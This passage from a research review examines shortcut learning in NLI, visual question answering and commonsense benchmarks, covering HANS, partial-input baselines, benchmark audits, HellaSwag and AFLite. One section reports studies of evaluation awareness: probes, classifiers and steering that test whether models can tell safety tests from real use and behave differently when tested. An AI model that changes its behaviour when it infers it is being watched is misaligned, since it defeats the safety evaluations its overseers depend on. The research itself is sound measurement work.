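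*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates to test whether models follow this rule or either of two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest, which are its conflict cases. The table shows how BERT did after training on MultiNLI. Chance is 50%.

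| Rule: answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Example where the rule fails | Accuracy where the rule is right | Accuracy where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer" / "The lawyer visited the doctors" | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced" / "The lawyer danced" | 99% | 4% |
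| a complete clause or phrase of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" | 98% | 16% |

Three older models did even worse, scoring at most 11% on any group of conflict cases. BERT was 84% accurate on MultiNLI, so it wasn't answering "entailment" to everything. The pairs were also solvable, since linguists got 97% of them right. Ordinary online workers got only 76%, but unlike the models, they made about as many mistakes on one half of the pairs as on the other.

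The HANS results are strong evidence that models use word overlap as a shortcut. But a model must read the premise to compare its words with those in the hypothesis, so the results show that models can use the premise badly, not that they ignore it.

The cause was mainly the training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples in MultiNLI that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could get them right by adding a second shortcut and keeping the first. BERT already had the capacity to represent a better rule, since it scored 100% on every part of the test when the researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data.

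BERT had not necessarily learned the general principle, though. When the researchers left some templates out of the added examples, its performance on those templates was uneven. In one case, after training on added examples in which a passive premise did not entail the hypothesis, BERT wrongly predicted non-entailment for every passive example in which the premise did entail it.

### How a few conflict cases help

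Later pretrained models did better on HANS without any added examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several on MultiNLI in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. The smaller version of BERT scored 62.5% on HANS overall, and the larger version scored 71.4%. The larger version of RoBERTa, which has the same design as the larger BERT but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. A BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%.

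These overall scores include the half of HANS where the overlap rule gives the right answer. If RoBERTa got nearly all of that half right, its 77.1% overall implies about 54% on the conflict cases. That is far above BERT's 4% to 16% but well below the linguists' performance.

Tu and colleagues suspected that pretraining helps models learn from the few conflict cases in the training data. By their count, in 727 of MultiNLI's 393,000 examples, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. They removed non-entailed examples from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did no better than chance on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random made no difference. Since 6.4% is about 25,000 examples, far more than 727, pairs with high but incomplete overlap probably help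 too.

BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. LaBonte and Muthukumar found the same order in their much simpler network, which learned the cue first and the core feature later. A developer who stops training when ordinary test accuracy levels off will therefore tend to get a model that relies more on the shortcut.

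Some conflict cases are harder to learn from than others. Tu and colleagues ran the same comparison on a task where models decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data had 247 conflict cases, which were question pairs with identical words but different meanings. Pretraining barely helped on a test set of such pairs, and every model scored below 45%. The test sentences were longer and more complex than those in HANS, and models learned slowly even when trained on thousands of such pairs.

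*UNMASK* (2026) confirms that ordinary training on MultiNLI still produces the overlap rule in BERT. The model scored 84.6% on MultiNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the conflict cases for the broadest version of the rule. In the same paper, BERT was also trained with *product-of-experts*, which gives less weight to examples that a suspected shortcut already predicts. With shortcuts found by an automated search, this raised accuracy on those conflict cases to 54.3% and lowered accuracy on MultiNLI by less than a point. The improvement varied a lot between runs, but it suggests that the original data contain enough information to learn something better than the overlap rule.

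### Newer language models

Large language models can attempt HANS from a written prompt, without training on MultiNLI. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 got 100%, 73.5% and 80% of the conflict cases right for the three rules. When they put three solved MultiNLI examples in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got less than 4% of the conflict cases right for each rule, but nearly 100% of the cases where the rules gave the correct answer.

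A model can also produce this BERT-like pattern by answering "entailment" every time. With the same kind of prompt, a smaller model, ChatGLM3, got 100% of the entailed pairs right and none of the others. It scored only 35.6% on ordinary MultiNLI examples, about what it would get by always answering "entailment". Llama 2 scored 57.8% on the ordinary examples, so a constant answer can't fully explain its results.

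Training such models on NLI data can still teach them patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) trained two commercial models on 10,000 SNLI examples. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 85.0% to 92.5% on SNLI, but its average accuracy on difficult NLI datasets fell from 64.8% to 59.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI and fell from 76.9% to 65.9% on the difficult datasets. Both models still did much better on the difficult datasets than RoBERTa, which averaged 42.6% after training on all of SNLI.

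The experiment doesn't identify what the models learned, which might have been giveaway words or just the SNLI workers' idea of what counts as a contradiction. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) points to one cue. In entailed pairs, the hypothesis tends to use a more common verb or other predicate than the premise. Language models trained on NLI data learned this pattern and did poorly on examples that reversed it.

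### Changing the premise

None of these experiments directly tests whether a model ignores the premise when the hypothesis gives the answer away, but Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They point out that a hypothesis-only model has to use the cue because it receives nothing else. A person trained only on hypotheses would also learn to cheat, but might learn to do the task properly if shown both sentences.

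A copy of RoBERTa trained on only the hypotheses in SNLI was 70% accurate, and a copy trained on both the premises and the hypotheses was 91% accurate. The full-input copy was also generally more confident in the correct label. This suggests that it used the premise, but the 21-point gain could come from difficult examples, and the model could still ignore the premise on examples with an obvious giveaway.

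The researchers chose test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, which showed that a shortcut could solve them. The bag-of-words model received both sentences, but only as a collection of words and short phrases. The researchers then rewrote each premise by hand to change the correct label, and kept the hypothesis the same.

In one example, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a green field, so the hypothesis is a contradiction. In the new premise, an ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is entailed. A model that ignores the premise must give the same answer both times, so if it was right before the edit, it will be wrong afterwards.

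One researcher wrote the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. They mostly agreed. The edits covered 50 SNLI examples for each of the six possible label changes. The table gives the full-input model's accuracy on the edited examples.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
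| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%. The model had not been trained on edited examples, and the hypotheses still contained whatever cues had revealed the original labels.

Another 300 examples came from a related task, in which a third sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If a man is sitting in a restaurant, for instance, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. A model that saw only the third sentence was 65% accurate, and one that saw all three sentences was 82% accurate. The researchers then edited the hypothesis so that the third sentence had the opposite effect. The model that saw all three sentences was right on 76% of the examples changed in one direction and 75% of those changed in the other.

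The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the edited SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others, well below the 33% and 50% expected from guessing. It mostly kept its old answers, so the edits didn't introduce obvious new giveaway words. Its scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately included examples it had originally got right.

These results show that the full-input model did not ignore the premise. It changed its answer correctly in most cases, on examples where a shortcut would have sufficed. The hypothesis-only model's 70% score showed that a model could do well without the premise, but it didn't show what this RoBERTa model had learned to do. Srikanth and Rudinger recommend treating partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs".

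The model may still rely partly on the cue. It was wrong on 27% of the edited SNLI examples, compared with 9% of ordinary ones, and the tables give the best of five training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse. Accuracy was lowest, at 42%, on neutral examples changed to entailment. That figure is based on only 50 examples and has a margin of error of about 14 points, but it is clearly lower than the rest, and the model's wrong answers on these examples were mostly "neutral", the original label.

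The giveaway words may not be the reason for that weak result. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds that a hypothesis-only model is much more confident about contradictions than about neutral examples. If giveaway words in the hypothesis caused the errors, the full model should have done worst on contradictions changed to entailment, but it got 90% of them right. A neutral hypothesis often contains an extra detail, such as a person's motive, and the model may instead have struggled to recognise that detail in the new premise.

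The edits also can't show that the model reasoned well about the premise. When someone rewrites a premise to support a hypothesis, the two sentences may share more words, and the overlap rule would then give the right answer. The bag-of-words model's failure doesn't rule out this shortcut, because that model adds up evidence from separate words and phrases and can't check whether a word appears in both sentences. RoBERTa can make that comparison, and the HANS results suggest that models like it sometimes rely too much on word overlap.

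### Questions about pictures

In visual question answering, a model receives a picture and a question about it, and here also the question alone often suggests the answer. For example, "tennis" might be the answer to most questions that begin "What sport". *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) reports that a model given only the questions scored 43.0% on VQA v2, a standard dataset for this task. A basic model that also received the pictures scored 51.6%, and MCB, which had won a 2016 competition, scored 59.7%.

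The researchers rearranged the dataset into a new version, VQA-CP, in which the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. In the version made from an earlier edition of the dataset, "white" was a common answer to colour questions in training, while "black" was the most common in the test. They then trained the same kinds of model on VQA-CP, and the basic full-input model's score fell to 19.7%. The table compares MCB with the question-only model.

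| Type of question | Question only, original data | MCB, original data | Question only, VQA-CP | MCB, VQA-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 68.0% | 77.9% | 35.1% | 41.0% |
| Number | 31.0% | 37.5% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Other | 27.2% | 51.8% | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| All | 43.0% | 59.7% | 16.0% | 36.3% |

The fall from 59.7% to 36.3% shows that MCB relied heavily on the usual answers, but it probably exaggerates how much the original version relied on them. By design, no combination of question type and answer appears in both the training and test sets of VQA-CP, so a model had to give answers it had never seen for that type of question. This could hurt even a model that examined the picture carefully. The models tested on VQA-CP were also new copies, trained on data in which the shortcut was harder to unlearn.

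MCB's use of the picture varied with the question. On VQA-CP's number questions, it did hardly any better than the model given no pictures. On the "other" questions, which include those about colours and sports, it scored 40.6% against that model's 7.1%, so it was clearly using the picture. Counting objects is difficult, and MCB may have given common answers where it could get little from the picture. The speech classifiers built on WavLM similarly relied most on silence when they had the least other evidence.

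## Does the argument reach models never trained on the dataset?

Most of the models discussed so far had trained on the dataset or a close relative of it. People now mostly use large models by *prompting* them, which means writing a question that the model answers without any training on the task. If the prompt also contains no solved examples, researchers call the test *zero-shot*. A prompted model may still have trained on data much like the benchmark, and it can also pick up a cue from examples in the prompt. If neither happens, premise 4, that the larger model trains on similar data, seems false, and a cue-only model's score would be no guide to what the larger model has learned.

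### Training a model on the test questions

The benchmark audit by Brown and colleagues measures how much of a visual benchmark a model could answer by learning the patterns in its text. It has five steps:

1. Divide the benchmark's questions at random into five parts, called *folds*.
2. Train the language model Qwen2-7B on the questions, answer options and correct answers in four of the folds. The model never receives an image or video.
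3. Test it on the fifth fold. On a multiple-choice question, its score is the probability it gives to the correct option. On a question with a numerical answer, it gets partial credit for coming close.
4. Repeat until every fold has served once as the test, and average the scores.
5. Subtract the score that the same model got on the same questions before this training.

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Gain |
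|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two benchmarks with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, are built from question templates, which leave regular patterns in the answers. For example, in CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is closer in none of 42. MMMU consists of varied exam questions with figures, and the model learned almost nothing from them.

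The size of the gains depends on the scoring. Before training, the model often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter, and the researchers gave these answers the credit expected from guessing. Marking them wrong would raise the gain to about 18.4 points, but part of that increase would come from the model learning the answer format. On MMMU, the gain is 5.4 points when measured by how often the model's top choice is correct.

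A zero-shot test without images would not have shown the difference between some of these benchmarks. Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer without images. Training then added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues also ran a faster audit with a *random forest*, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are hand-made features, such as the type of question, the objects it mentions and the average correct answer for those objects in the training folds. With random folds, the forest scored 43.0 on VSI-Bench, compared with 34.0 for giving the most frequent answer to each type of question. On CV-Bench it scored 56.1, compared with 41.8 for guessing.

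Random folds can inflate such a model's score because VSI-Bench has several questions about the same room. A question that reveals the order in which objects appear in a video helps with other questions about that video. When the researchers kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the forest's score fell to 38.8, mostly because it did worse on the order of appearance. Grouping CV-Bench's questions by image lowered the forest's score there only to 55.7. Qwen2-7B's gain on VSI-Bench was 17.0 points with questions grouped by room, compared with 17.9 with random folds, so most of what it had learned applied to new rooms.

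### Why this isn't a prompted model's score

Before each test, the audit model had seen the correct answers to four-fifths of the benchmark. For VSI-Bench, that is about 4,100 of 5,130 questions, enough to learn that the answer to a counting question is usually "2". A prompted model has seen none of those answers. Qwen2-7B had the capacity to use these patterns all along, but it scored only 24.7 before it saw the answers.

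The forest resembles a prompted model even less, because its input includes statistics about correct answers. On questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. It scored 61.4, compared with 29.9 for always giving the most frequent answer. Dishwashers, for example, average 90.4 cm in their longest dimension, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm.

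A prompted model could make a good guess about dishwashers too, because its training text covers household appliances. But nothing in that text about books would suggest that they are nearly always the closer object in one benchmark's questions. A prompted model's ability to use a cue the audit finds therefore depends on whether the cue reflects the world or only the benchmark.

### Similar training data

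A developer can teach a model the benchmark's patterns without using the test set. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 new questions about rooms from the training portions of the same video collections. They then trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, on these questions.

| LLaVA-Video-7B on VSI-Bench | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
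| Before training | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| After training | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 |

The trained model's score without video is close to what Qwen2-7B reached by training on the test questions. A shared process for generating questions is therefore enough for Premise 4, even if the questions and rooms differ. Even then, a developer could truthfully report that the model had never trained on the benchmark.

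The training probably taught the model something about videos as well as shortcuts. On a version of the benchmark from which the researchers had removed many guessable questions, the model gained 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without. On the full benchmark it gained 20.4 points with video and 18.8 without, but the small difference doesn't mean it learned almost nothing about videos. The two gains come from separate tests, and a model that had learned to measure rooms from the video would get many of the same questions right as one that had learned typical room sizes.

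### Knowledge from elsewhere

On MMMU, prompted models do well without the images even though the audit found little to learn from the test set. GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, correctly answered 52.3% of the 847 multiple-choice questions without seeing the images. This may understate its ability, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

The effect of model size also points to general knowledge. Brown and colleagues compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision, another model that accepts images, built on language models of three sizes. On MMMU, scores without images rose with size, and moving to a larger language model helped more than adding images did. On VSI-Bench, scores without video stayed flat. A larger language model has generally learned more of what an exam tests, but its size gives it no information about how often a template's answer is "2".

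Brown and colleagues count both kinds of success as shortcuts because neither requires the image. By the definition used here, only the template patterns are shortcut features. Knowing a fact about chemistry remains useful outside MMMU, though a question that needs only that fact is a poor test of vision. We can't tell from the blind scores whether a model worked out an answer from such knowledge or had seen the question during pretraining.

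### Answering without the question

The same problem arises in text. In *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested language models for memorised questions by giving them multiple-choice tests with the questions removed. The models saw a few solved examples in the same form, then only the four answer options. In 11 of 12 cases, across four models and three benchmarks, they did better than always choosing the most common letter would have done. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on HellaSwag, where it chose the right ending for a passage 58.5% of the time without seeing the passage.

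The researchers tested whether the models had memorised the answers by showing them questions whose options carried no useful information. In one version, the correct answer appeared next to all four letters. In the others, the options were blank or missing. A model that had memorised the correct letter could still give it, but only one result was even slightly better than always choosing the most common letter. This rules out simple recall of the letter, but not every kind of familiarity with the questions.

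Next, they tested whether models could recognize a correct option without seeing the others. They showed each option alone and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted two of four options and one was right, it scored 0.5, the chance of picking the right one of the two at random. If it rejected all four, it scored 0.25. On ARC and MMLU, two benchmarks of factual and scientific questions, models did worse when judging options separately than when they saw all four, so the models must have been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better with the options separated. People wrote HellaSwag's correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of a single ending may reveal its source.

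The models could also sometimes guess the missing question. When asked to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, they did about as well as when they answered from the options alone. The researchers examined 43 ARC cases in which Llama 2 chose the correct answer and wrote a question that could be answered from the options. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original.

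Guessing the question takes knowledge and inference, so an options-only score can overstate how much a model relies on crude cues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) extended the test to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in about half the cases, and its length made little difference. The written reasoning, which passed the researchers' tests of faithfulness, included attempts to infer the missing question. Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw. As with the hypothesis-only models, though, these tests don't show what a model does when given the whole input.

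### Cues in the prompt

The options-only prompts in *Artifacts or Abduction* contained between 5 and 25 solved examples. Language models can learn a task from such examples without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The examples then serve as training data, so premise 4 can hold within a single prompt. In all ten HellaSwag examples, the answer marked correct was a human-written ending. The experiment doesn't show whether the models learned to prefer such endings from these examples or already preferred them.

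Planting a cue in the examples tests this more directly. For instance, if every positive film review in a prompt contains the same irrelevant word, a model may label the next review positive because it contains that word. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) found that models exploited shortcuts in their prompts, on both classification and information extraction, and that larger models were more likely to do so.

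The examples in a short prompt can easily all agree with a cue, and then nothing in the prompt distinguishes the cue from the intended task. If a cue is right 85% of the time and someone picks five examples at random, the chance that all five agree with it is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. With 20 examples, the chance falls to about 4%.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys the work that followed, but the later results complicate the claim about size. In the 2026 experiments by Kukreja and colleagues described earlier, larger models copied more arbitrary words from their context but were better at resisting false statements in it. Solved examples can also strengthen a tendency that a model already has. When Llama 2 followed the word-overlap rule on HANS, its prompt contained only three examples from MultiNLI, far too few to have taught it the rule from scratch.

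### Prompts that look like tests

Developers test whether a model refuses harmful requests and assume it will behave the same way with real users. But if a simple classifier could tell safety tests from real use by the wording of the prompts, a large model could too, and it might behave differently when tested. More testing might not help. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a model switches to a single strategy whenever it infers that someone is testing it, any number of tests can reveal only that strategy.

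*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that classifiers using only words and pairs of words could separate the labels in all 14 public safety datasets where they could be scored. Their *AUROC*, the chance that a random example of one class scores higher than a random example of the other, ranged from 0.70 to 1.00, where guessing gives 0.50. But the classifiers were predicting each dataset's own labels, not whether a text came from a test or from real use. The result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that wording also distinguishes tests from real use.

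Other researchers have trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity instead of on the text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that such classifiers could tell malicious prompts in safety benchmarks from ordinary instructions with 98% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 8% and 37% on versions of the prompts cleaned to control for surface patterns. The ordinary instructions came from Alpaca and Dolly, which were made for training models, so this isn't quite a comparison with real use either.

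Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B to separate real users' prompts from standard benchmark questions on knowledge and mathematics, matched for length. She then had another model rewrite the users' prompts in the form of benchmark questions, and the classifier labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. Rewriting the original prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the classifier was responding to the layout.

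The same classifier labelled none of the prompts in two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as tests. These prompts are plain requests and don't look like exam questions. The classifiers in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), which were based on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, did label safety benchmarks as tests. Their training data included direct questions about whether the model knew it was being evaluated. Which prompts such a classifier labels as tests depends on its training examples, so its success is weak evidence that a large model distinguishes tests from other prompts in the same way.

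Devbunova also trained a classifier on data in which tests and real prompts each appeared in both formats. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten user prompts. The classifier may have recognised the context itself, or it may only have learned to recognise one dialogue dataset, because all the informal "tests" were opening lines from that dataset.

### Asking the models themselves

Researchers can ask large models directly whether a conversation is a test, rather than infer their ability from small classifiers. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models about 746 conversations. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. The researchers used some labelled conversations to choose the wording of the questions for each model, but did not train the models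 to recognise tests.

Part of this success may come from cues that have little to do with testing. Of the 413 test conversations, 76% were ordinary chats and the rest were longer tasks in which a model acted as an agent. Of the 333 real conversations, only 56% were chats. Labelling every chat a test and every agent task real would give an AUROC of about 0.60. Models also judged conversations partly by which model had written the replies. Every model rated Claude Opus 4.5's replies as the most typical of real use, and which model replied explained 11% of the variation in ratings of real conversations.

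Open models did worse when researchers controlled for format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them on chat transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's prompts, where format and context vary separately, the best result was 0.622, from a model with only one billion weights. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. This drop may partly reflect the prompts rather than the models' ability, since a line of everyday dialogue gives little sign that it belongs to a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models depend less on format.

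Here too, a model can encode information that it doesn't use in its answers. Nayan and colleagues rewrote a set of prompts in ways that lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at identifying tests from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A linear classifier trained on the model's activity for the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones.

Models' comments about being tested are a poor guide too. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar classifier for each of six models. It separated real users' prompts from those in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, but only at each model's best layer, and at some layers it did worse than guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's responses to the benchmark gave no sign that the model thought it was being tested, and the classifier's score barely predicted which responses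 gave such a sign.

None of this shows that models behave better when they recognise a test. Nayan and colleagues tested for such a change by adding a sentence to harmful requests and measuring how often 35 models complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the added sentence said that a grader would assess the response, but it fell slightly further, to 12.2%, when the sentence said that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made some models more compliant, one of them by 30 percentage points.

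The researchers also altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B along the direction that distinguishes tests from real use. Pushing it towards "real use" lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "test" raised the rate by the same amount. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. So the distinction can influence this model's behaviour, but the effect is the opposite of what testers fear. The experiment doesn't show that the wording of an ordinary test prompt would shift the model's activity enough to change its behaviour.

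## What does a small model's failure show?

If a larger model can apply the same rule as a small model, it could do at least as well as the small model did with the cue. But a small model's failure doesn't limit how well the larger model could do. If the small model scores 50% on a task with two labels, the best rule available to the larger model could have any accuracy from 50% to 100%, and that rule could still be a shortcut. The small model may have failed because its input left out part of the cue, because the rule was too complex for it, or because its training went badly.

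Researchers have treated a baseline model's failure as evidence that a dataset is sound, and some have built benchmarks by removing the examples a weaker model could solve.

### Cues that only the whole input reveals

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built versions of SNLI with a trivial giveaway that no partial-input baseline can find. In one version, they added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The two code words together determine the label:

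| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a model given only one of the code words learns nothing about the label. A model given both can get every answer right by memorising nine combinations. In Shannon's terms, each code word alone carries 0 bits about the label, and the two together carry all of the label's log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits.

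A hypothesis-only model could still use the ordinary words in SNLI's sentences that give away the label, so Feng and colleagues also describe a stricter version whose examples contain only the nine pairs of code words. In that version, the hypothesis-only and premise-only baselines can do no better than chance, while a full-input model can score 100%.

Nobody would put such a code into a dataset by accident, but SNLI has milder cues of this kind. A BERT classifier scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6%. The extra 4.5 points amount to 15% of the "hard" examples, which the hypothesis-only model got wrong.

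In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". The model correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because similar training examples had premises about people smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because they think a person would find the noun useless. That is debatable, since people tend to smile at cameras, so the noun is weak but real evidence against crying. Either way, a model could solve some of the hard examples without reading most of the premise.

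The null result on MMMU has the same limit, because the audit couldn't detect cues that combine the text with the figures.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

A baseline's failure can also mislead when the model receives the whole cue but is too weak to use it. SWAG, a commonsense benchmark with 113,000 questions, is a clear example. Each question gives the start of a video caption and asks which of four endings comes next. In most questions, the right ending comes from the real caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

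Machine-written endings might be recognisable by their style, so for *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) generated 1,023 of them per question and chose among them by *adversarial filtering*. In each round, they trained a group of small classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones. In the other 20%, they replaced wrong endings that the classifiers spotted with ones that fooled the classifiers. Over many rounds, the classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

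The best model they tested on the finished benchmark scored 59.2%, against 88% for people. They warned that "subtle artifacts still likely remain", because the filters checked only style. One of their own results was a sign of this, since a model with pretrained word representations scored 43.6% when given only the endings, where guessing gives 25%.

BERT appeared within months and scored 86.7%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why and found that BERT scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. The earlier model had scored 43.6% on the same partial input, so it had missed most of what the endings gave away. BERT also relied little on word order, losing less than 10 points when the context was present but the words of each ending were shuffled.

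Filtering again with BERT as the classifier lowered BERT's accuracy only to about 75% on endings from SWAG's original language model. A filter can only choose among the candidates it has, and BERT could recognise nearly all of these as machine-written. When GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the endings, the same procedure brought BERT's accuracy below 30%.

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. Its 70,000 questions come from video captions and from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the result and people 95.6%. To estimate how stronger models would do, Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow endings with the smaller version of BERT and tested the larger one, which has three times as many weights. It scored 63%, and they concluded that a model stronger than the filter would do better but not solve the task.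 A rough extrapolation suggested that reaching human-level performance would take a billion hours on a single graphics processor, unless algorithms improved.

Later models did much better, but part of their success doesn't require the context, the text that precedes the endings. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) tested ten language models on HellaSwag with and without the context. About 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same when the researchers removed the context or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler. Shown all four endings, the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 was right on about 92% of questions with the context and 70% without it, and even the lower score was far better than BERT's with the context. OLMo 2, a model of the same size, scored about 86% with the context and 50% without it.

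The flaws are often obvious. Chizhov and colleagues used another language model to annotate all 10,042 questions in the public test data, and checked a sample against human judgments. In 85.1% of the questions, at least one wrong ending was utterly implausible. Grammatical errors or typos appeared in the wrong endings of 68.6% of questions but in the right ending of only 24.1%. The filter had kept endings that BERT rated as plausible, and evidently many of these were nonsensical.

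The researchers attribute the results mainly to these flaws rather than to models having seen the benchmark in training, but their evidence can't fully separate the two explanations. The right endings come from existing captions and web pages, so a model may assign them a higher probability simply because they were in its training data.

### What remains after AFLite

SWAG's method needs a large supply of spare wrong answers. *AFLite*, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced for another commonsense benchmark, works on any labelled dataset by discarding examples instead of rewriting them. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, analysed it and applied it to SNLI and other datasets. It works as follows:

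1. Train a large model on a small part of the data, 10% in the case of SNLI, and set that part aside. Use the model to convert every other example into a fixed list of numbers.
2. Split the converted examples at random, train a linear classifier on one portion and let it predict the labels of the rest. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Give each example a *predictability score*, the share of these predictions that were correct.
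4. Discard the examples with the highest scores, up to a set number per round and only if they exceed a threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with what is left. Stop when too few examples exceed the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different models in step 1. The table shows the accuracy of an older model (ESIM) and of RoBERTa after training and testing on each filtered version.

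| Model used for filtering | ESIM | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 61.5% | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 54.2% | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

Filtering with ESIM lowered ESIM's accuracy by 27 points but RoBERTa's by only 14. As with SWAG, removing the examples a weaker model can predict leaves others that a stronger model can still predict. Even after the strictest filter cut the training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000, a hypothesis-only model scored 48.5%, well above the 33% that guessing would give with balanced labels.

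RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 examples chosen at random, so the smaller training set didn't make the task harder. But some of the fall in accuracy is expected, because discarding the examples that a model finds predictable will lower the scores of similar models whether those examples were predictable from a shortcut or were simply easy. People's scores fell by 10 points too, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy examples.

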